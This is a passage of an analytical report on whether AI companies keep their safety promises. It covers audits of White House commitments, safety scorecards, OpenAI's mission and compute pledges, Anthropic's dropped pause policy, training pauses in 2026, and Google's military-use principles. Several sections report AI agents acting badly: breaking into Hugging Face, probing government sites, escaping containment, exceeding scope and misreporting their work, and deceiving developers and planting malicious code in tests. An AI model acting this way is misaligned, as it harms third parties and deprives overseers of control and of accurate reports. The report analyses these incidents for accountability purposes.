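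The experiments need more care to apply to AI companies, because the people in them were not executives. A Mechanical Turk worker decided alone whether to lie for a few cents to an employer they would probably never deal with again, whereas the head of an AI company decides whether to release a model worth billions of dollars, with lawyers, investors and colleagues watching. The executive faces a far greater temptation, but also a far greater chance that somebody will object. It isn't clear that statements of values become less effective as the lies become more serious, since Burbano and Chiles found no effect on false bonus claims in their first experiment and a fairly clear one in their second.

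These studies also differ from the AI case in who is harmed. List and Momeni measured whether workers cheated their employer, as did Burbano and Chiles, while the worry about AI companies is that they will harm outsiders. A stirring mission could make an engineer more honest with her managers but also, because she trusts their intentions, more willing to help them rush out a dangerous model. McNamara and colleagues' scenarios come closer, since cheating on an emissions test harms the public, but their participants only had to imagine the cheating.

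AI companies' employees also differ from these workers in ways that could make a mission affect them more. Many chose their employer partly for its mission, and they hear about it for years instead of reading one paragraph. Burbano and Chiles expect that the effects they found would be larger in longer jobs. List and Momeni couldn't tell whether a socially responsible employer attracts more honest people, because about 95% of workers accepted the job whether or not they had read about the donation first. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether a mission changes who applies, which may be the main way it works at an AI company.

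Kanze and colleagues' result is probably the easiest for an AI company to act on. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Organizations that move fast really do break things* argues that the result matters especially for fast-growing technology firms, whose uncompromising pursuit of growth may make them vulnerable to unethical conduct. The proposed cause, that people in a hurry stop consulting rules they know, would also apply to a safety review held the night before a launch, although discrimination in a franchise is very different from the safety of an AI model.

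Statistics on AI companies will not fill these gaps soon. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could compare many signatories with many similar companies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the best-known ones all say they want to benefit humanity, which leaves no comparison group.

A large AI company could run a better experiment on itself. It makes many small decisions about whether a new feature needs more testing before release. For a year, it could put the relevant promise from its safety framework at the top of a random half of the review forms, then compare how often reviewers asked for more tests with and without it. Outside experts could judge whether the extra tests were worth running. This would cost almost nothing and would measure real decisions by the people who make them. The experiment would not cover the most important decisions, such as whether to release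 a new flagship model, because a company makes too few of them to randomise.

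## Audits of whether AI companies keep their public promises

Outsiders can audit an AI company's promise by looking for evidence that the company kept it. The most detailed audit covers eight promises that companies made to the White House. The companies said they would test models before release, share information about risks, protect models from theft, reward people who report flaws, label AI-made images and sound, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises carried no penalties, and the White House didn't arrange for anyone to check them.

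### How the White House audit worked

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies on each of 30 yes-or-no questions, which split up the eight promises using the White House's wording. The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled its own score. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the researchers couldn't find any.

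One question came from a promise to publish the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models described several kinds of red-teaming, by people and by software, inside and outside the company, but left out the results, so Amazon got no point. Only five of the 16 companies got the point. Anthropic was one of them, because it published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including some from tests that used images as well as text. Amazon may have tested Nova more thoroughly than Anthropic tested Claude, but the question scored only whether companies had published their results as promised.

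Other questions were much harder to answer. For example, companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, without saying how. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta therefore earned the point for working with two organisations that fight child abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

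Two of the researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, though the team called it substantial. All four researchers discussed the remaining items until they settled on a score. They attributed many of the initial disagreements to the wording of the promises, which suggests that the public would also find it hard to agree that a company had broken one.

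### What the companies scored

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies whose models don't produce images or sound still got full marks for labelling them, which raised the average. Without the labelling promise, the average would be 47%.

All 16 companies published descriptions of what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. None had a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI. Fifteen companies listed inappropriate uses of their models, but only 12 listed appropriate ones, and OpenAI, which had the highest score, was not among the 12. California didn't require developers to publish intended uses until 2026.

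The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Its detailed table gives 23%, with 10 companies at zero, because Palantir gets all three points there but zero in the summary.

A score of zero for security is only weak evidence of poor security, though, because a company with excellent defences has good reasons not to describe them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures they looked for. The others could probably have disclosed a little more without helping thieves.

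The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers doubt the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect the promises suited the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, because the company signed in July but scored 37%, below the September group's average. The other six July signatories averaged 74%. All six are large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association.

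Forum membership accounts for a little of that lead, since Amazon and Anthropic each earned two points through it. But the main difference seems to be the kind of company. Large developers were probably already doing much of what the White House asked. If so, their high scores are evidence that they acted consistently with their promises, but not that the promises constrained them.

### What published evidence misses

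Scoring silence as failure is only partly fair to the companies. One of the eight promises was to publish reports, and seven of the 30 questions covered it. A company that published nothing in answer to those questions broke that promise. The average score on those seven questions was 64%.

The other seven promises didn't commit companies to publishing anything. Wang and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that companies made these promises in public, said they supported transparency, and were supposed to be earning the public's trust. That is a good argument that companies should have published evidence, but a company that published none may still have kept its promises. The 53% is therefore the share of questions for which the researchers found adequate public evidence. Companies may have kept more of their promises than that, or fewer if they overstated what they had done.

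OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, which the researchers judged mainly on its o1 model. Earlier in 2024, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An audit based only on companies' own documents can't account for such reports.

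Vague promises are also easy to keep. Companies had agreed to offer bounties, prizes or similar rewards for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a programme arguably complied even if it excluded many problems with the models. In mid-2024, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks on this promise. Microsoft may have improved its programme by then, but a company could also have earned full marks with a programme that excluded the flaws people most wanted reported.

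An auditor can ask companies for information they haven't published. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon for a statement on its progress while preparing a report on all the signatories. But companies tend to rate their own progress generously. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information because it had published material on its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because the promise was to share information with governments and other companies beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI.

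Private reporting could make audits based on public documents less accurate over time. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state confidential risk summaries. A company could fully satisfy its regulator and still score zero with an outside auditor who sees only public documents. Partnership on AI also examined how well 13 organisations publicly documented the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress.

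The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem than any of these for judging whether the promises constrained companies. Every company in the White House audit had signed. The researchers could have applied the same 30 questions to Mistral and xAI, which hadn't. If those companies had also scored about 53%, the promises would probably have made little difference. A score of 20% would have been weak evidence that signing mattered, because companies that already behave well find it easier to sign. The researchers also didn't score any company's conduct before July 2023. They recommend that companies publish reports explaining what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway, but few companies would want to admit that a promise had changed nothing.

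### Two scorecards that track change

An audit repeated every year can at least show whether companies are getting better or worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 questions to measure what developers disclose about their large general-purpose models, such as how much they pay the people who prepare training data. It covers these disclosures whether or not a company promised to make them.

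*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that AI companies' average transparency score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023. The average later rose, then fell to 40 in the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored highest in that edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, according to an aicatnews article of the same title.

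The test has changed since 2024, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that companies have become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the researchers made several questions harder to satisfy. They also scored some companies for the first time, including the two that came last, which lowered the average. Readers can better judge whether a particular company has become less open by comparing its answers to the questions that stayed the same.

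A high transparency score doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises. IBM came first for transparency in 2025, but it had earned only 53% in the White House audit, with no points for red-teaming or for protecting model weights. The two results don't contradict each other, because the assessments had different dates and questions.

The other scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. They used public material, including news reports, and companies' answers to a survey, which can reveal facts the companies haven't published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first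 time for the previous edition. The institute had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so companies might reasonably suspect bias in its choice of indicators, but the experts set the grades.

The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the latest grade for safety frameworks. It also marks which companies signed an earlier set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

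| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F |
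| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got worse, one improved and three stayed the same. The highest grade any of the nine companies received for existential safety was a D+. This area concerns whether a company could prevent its AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

A company that took few precautions would fail whatever it had promised, so these grades don't measure broken promises. But the reviewers also looked at earlier promises, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

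An auditor who checked those four companies only against their current frameworks would miss the promises they have deleted, so audits need to report these as well as broken promises.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They mainly promised to write safety frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would act to reduce them. This is much easier to check than a promise to protect children, because an auditor can simply see whether each company has written the document.

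Checking whether a company's framework is good takes more work than checking whether it was published. The study of twelve companies' frameworks by Stelling and colleagues comes close to an audit of the Seoul commitments. It found that most frameworks hedged on major steps such as pausing development, which suggests that companies could publish what they had promised without binding themselves to much.

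The safety framework grades also allow a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Among the signatories, Mistral got an F and Z.ai got a D-. The two companies that hadn't signed got the same grades, an F for DeepSeek and a D- for Alibaba Cloud. The four highest grades all went to signatories, but these were the large American developers, and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks before the summit. Seven signatories and two other companies are far too few to show whether signing made a difference, and the reviewers weren't grading the Seoul promises themselves. Still, if signing had a strong effect, Mistral would probably have done better than an F two years later.

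### What to expect from the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that it lacked enforcement power.

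Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public check whether companies have kept them. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is imprecise. Its first commitment is that policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, but it sets no deadline. If there is no such framework in 2028, each group can blame the other two, or all three can say they are still working on it, so an auditor may never be able to mark the promise as broken.

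The promises also suit some signatories better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable general-purpose models, while Synthesia makes AI video presenters and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. An auditor who asked all ten the same questions might have to give a company points for precautions it had no reason to take, as happened with the labelling of images and sound. A later White House agreement on sexual images made without consent partly avoided this problem by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their services.

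An auditor could check the testing promise in an afternoon if it read, "By 9 May 2027, each company that trains frontier models will publish the results of an outside test of its most capable model, even if it uses that model only internally."

The Paris Call gives auditors a comparison group that the White House promises didn't, because Google and Meta haven't signed it. An auditor could record how all the large developers handle outside testing and incident alerts now, and again in a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft improved and Google and Meta didn't, signing might be part of the reason, although companies that already planned to improve would also have been the most willing to sign.

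## Case histories: changes to missions and safety promises

A case history can show whether a company changed its conduct before or after it changed its promise, which an audit can't. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten important promises, though OpenAI also appears to have kept some when doing so required sacrifices.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission in its annual tax return. The wording has some legal weight, because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it aimed to develop digital intelligence in the way most likely to help humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it wanted to help the world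 build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to work within a larger community and share its plans openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made building general-purpose AI the mission, and promised to develop safe AI itself instead of helping the world do so |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
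| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI changed its mission statement five times in nine years. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reaches six by counting the original as a change. The article is also wrong that "safely" was in every earlier filing. The word appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although returns before then mentioned "safe AI technology".

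The 2024 rewrite removed "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits are held to account, argues that these deletions signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of product safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He notes that the new text coincided with OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit company, and cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

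The dates fit this reading only partly. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in exchange for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment. Yet OpenAI still described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return in its filings for the next five tax years. By the end of that period, Microsoft had committed many billions more. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. OpenAI dropped the phrase from its filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, a month after regulators had agreed to the new structure.

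OpenAI therefore started seeking profits for investors about five years before it changed the text. The old phrase may have had some effect, since OpenAI capped its investors' returns and ordinary start-ups don't, but a cap of 100 times the investment still allowed very large profits. By 2024 the phrase was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's fundraising terms, and the revision that deleted it made the text more accurate.

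OpenAI probably changed its text on openness partway through its shift toward secrecy. It dropped the sentence about sharing from its return for 2018, but nonprofits file returns after the year ends. The deletion therefore probably came after February 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, citing the risk of misuse. It came well before 2023, when the company released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training data. Anyone who had noticed the deletion would have had some warning of this secrecy.

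The history of "safely" supports Ebrahim's argument the least. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. OpenAI's mission contained the word "safely" for two of those years. Two years after Leike resigned, when the word was no longer in the mission, OpenAI stopped training its newest models because of safety concerns. Ebrahim may be right about the company's priorities, but if so, they had probably shifted before the word was deleted, so the deletion is weak evidence of the change.

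### The new sentence and the 2018 charter

OpenAI had used two descriptions of its mission for years, and in its 2024 tax return it replaced the longer one with the shorter. The shorter one closely matches the opening of OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The articles add that the organisation doesn't exist for "the private gain of any person".

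OpenAI's Charter includes a definition and commitments that the tax return omits. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says that OpenAI will try to build safe AGI. It also promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

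In a reply that Gioino quotes, OpenAI says it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI, so "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The company also still mentions safety beside its mission elsewhere, for example in *Built for broad benefit*, where it writes that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about "safely", but it doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped the phrase about financial return.

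The new mission sentence is better than the old one in one respect. In its tax returns from 2021 to 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI, so a decision not to build it would have looked like failure. A company whose mission is for AGI to benefit everyone could succeed by waiting or by helping a competitor. The open letter quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, making the same distinction: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

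Ebrahim also thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it, an argument that doesn't depend on the dates. The omission hardly matters for a catastrophe, because nobody could claim that a disaster benefits all of humanity, but it matters more for smaller harms. Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI's products manipulated people psychologically and contributed to deaths. If a chatbot seriously harmed a few hundred users while helping millions, a director could more easily argue that it had benefited humanity than that it had done so safely.

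### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Even this promise was less exact than it looked, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would get 20 units, or five a year if it used them evenly. If OpenAI's annual use grew to 200 units by 2025, five units would be 2.5% of that year's total. Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI used would expect 40 units that year.

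OpenAI apparently didn't meet even the smaller figure. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that it had never received close to 20%, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. They also said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

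The four years had not run out, so OpenAI could in theory have provided most of the computing power later, through other teams. It has never published an account that would show whether it did. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that there is "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They defended the company's general approach to safety but didn't say how much computing power the team had received.

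OpenAI probably broke its promise because of competition for processors inside the company. Any processor the team used was unavailable for training or running products, which ChatGPT's success had made much more valuable. Only employees could see the breach as it happened. They could cite the published promise, which should have strengthened their position, but they had no power over the budget and in the end could only leave and talk about it.

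Still, the team might have received even less without the pledge, which probably also helped to recruit researchers. If so, it worked somewhat like the purposes of Thakor's pretenders, owners who attract motivated employees with a purpose and then don't pay for it. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the pledge sincerely in 2023 and later found it too expensive, but the researchers who joined because of it lost out either way.

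### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and specified safeguards for each. Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

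In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the most demanding safeguards into the second category. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

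Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reasons were that tests for dangerous abilities had often produced ambiguous results, that governments had done little, and that one company could hardly achieve the highest levels of security by itself. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that safety methods weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

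Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause was that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. That is a good argument, but it was just as good in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company most wants to continue, and Anthropic gave up its promise under that pressure. If the argument is right, changing the policy was the responsible decision, but outsiders should have given the original promise much less weight than its wording suggested.

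The replacement is also much easier to satisfy. A company in second place never has to delay, however dangerous its models are. Two companies that are nearly level could each sincerely believe the other is ahead, and then neither would have to delay.

Anthropic never announced a pause in training under the original promise. The promise may still have had an effect, because a company that has to choose between better safeguards and a pause has a strong reason to build the safeguards. The best evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic is probably its introduction of stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The policy required them because Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make biological or similar weapons. The protections cost money and inconvenienced some legitimate users.

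In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. It had announced no pause while that promise applied. In August the company insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Something other than the promise must explain the delay, perhaps the summer's incidents or OpenAI's example.

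### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says more about safeguards than about stopping development. Under the framework, the company won't release a model with "High" abilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model with "Critical" abilities, it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's top management can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

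OpenAI first halted some of its work in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, the company decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

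The framework clearly influenced part of this. After the decision of 7 August, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, whereas it had previously required this only for training and evaluations. A measurement led to a classification, which led to a new safeguard during development, as the framework prescribes.

But the first restrictions came before that decision, and the framework didn't require a pause. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Almost any company whose software had just attacked another business would have shut part of it down while investigating, with or without a published safety plan. The framework probably explains the special treatment of Astra better than it explains the wider halt.

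Altman gave a different explanation, writing that "we always said we would take action" if the company felt that its models' abilities were outstripping its work on safety. Axios treats this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, meaning that it acted against its intended goals. Altman's promise depends on the company's own judgment, so outsiders could never have shown that OpenAI had broken it. The promise could still have influenced people inside OpenAI who remembered it, but the evidence for that would be in their messages and meetings.

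On 25 September, OpenAI paused training again. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) instead links the pause to an internal model that had escaped a restricted training environment five days earlier.

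OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It named no test for the safeguards and no outsider to judge them. It also expected to need further pauses as AI developed, so it presented the decision as part of a continuing policy. In both the summer and September, however, it acted after incidents had occurred.

### What pausing cost, and who wanted it

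The pauses were probably not just for show, since OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and covers only some of OpenAI's computing. Still, the company began spending heavily on monitoring after an attack, whereas its public promise had apparently failed to get its researchers the processors they needed.

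OpenAI was also under pressure to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, former researchers had issued widely shared warnings and some employees had resigned. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. If staff pressure did contribute, this would fit the theory that employees help enforce a mission, although people can resign over a danger even if their employer never promised to prevent it.

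Lawmakers also applied pressure with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But just before the September pause became news, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to expect the White House to force it to stop.

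Existing law gave OpenAI another reason to take its framework seriously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its safety practices match the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Still, California's fines for breaking a framework are far smaller than the cost of stopping a major training run. Another break-in could bring much larger claims from victims and prosecutors. If legal risk caused the pauses, OpenAI was probably more worried about liability for what its agents might do than about fines for breaking its published framework.

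### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the September pause, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). She also criticised how the model reported its work to users. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

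This decision is hard to trace to a published standard. The Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds apply to dangerous abilities, and the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached the Critical one for cybersecurity. OpenAI released that model anyway on 3 September, with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour. The Model Spec describes how models should behave but doesn't specify how many failures should prevent a release. Jain mentioned a bar but didn't say where it was.

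OpenAI did give up something by holding the model back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came the day before DevDay, the company's annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a strong new product to sell. The company also had less to lose from a delay because it already had more demand than it could serve. Astra's popularity had left it so short of computing power that, by 11 September, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

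Product quality could explain much of the decision to withhold the model. Deception and unauthorised actions are safety problems, but they also make an agent worse at its job. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix one error, and it rewrites three other files and reports that it changed only one. The programmer may not find out until something breaks, and the company that sold the agent will lose a customer. A company with no mission might also have withheld this model, as it would any software with a serious bug.

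Publicity is a less convincing explanation. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a reputation for caution might have been useful there. However, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If OpenAI had wanted the credit, it would more likely have announced the decision first, unless it leaked the story. Jackson expects some people to claim that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound powerful to investors, but sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger.

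OpenAI also left the older model on sale. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model invented identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI may have had a consistent standard that GPT-6 narrowly passed and GPT-6.1 narrowly failed. It may also be easier to cancel a product that customers have never used than to withdraw one they depend on.

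Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because competitors may be less careful, and so may the company itself next time. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model while it worked on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published how GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 scored on the same tests of deception and unauthorised action, along with the pass mark it had set beforehand. If GPT-6.1 failed and the other two passed, OpenAI did apply its pass mark. If GPT-6.2 did no better than GPT-6.1, either OpenAI lowered the pass mark or something else had stopped the October release.

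## Case histories: limits on military use

Limits on military use are easier to test than OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1, because nobody outside the company knew the pass mark for that decision. An armed force that wants something a company has ruled out usually has to ask for it. The company must then refuse, change its rules, or interpret them to allow it.

### Google, from Project Maven to the 2025 principles

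In September 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google then had no published limit on military AI. After news of the contract spread, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The contract was small, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff had expected revenue from it to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

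Google published its AI principles six days later. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The staff protest explains both Google's decision to leave Project Maven and the principles, since staff had asked for a written policy in their letter. The principles can't explain the decision, because Google wrote them afterwards.

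In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

Google later signed other large contracts without changing the text. In 2021, it and Amazon agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry, under Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion. In 2022, it became one of four companies sharing Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Neither deal clearly broke the principles, because injuring people isn't the principal purpose of cloud computing. If an army rented image-recognition software and used it to choose targets one day a week, the software's principal purpose would still be recognising images.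 The word "implementation" might cover that use, but Google would have to know about the use to enforce the rule.

Staff protested again, with less success. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. That is a reason to sell more to democratic armies, but a poor reason to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy shouldn't need such surveillance. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't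 name any product it would refuse to build.

### OpenAI's deleted ban

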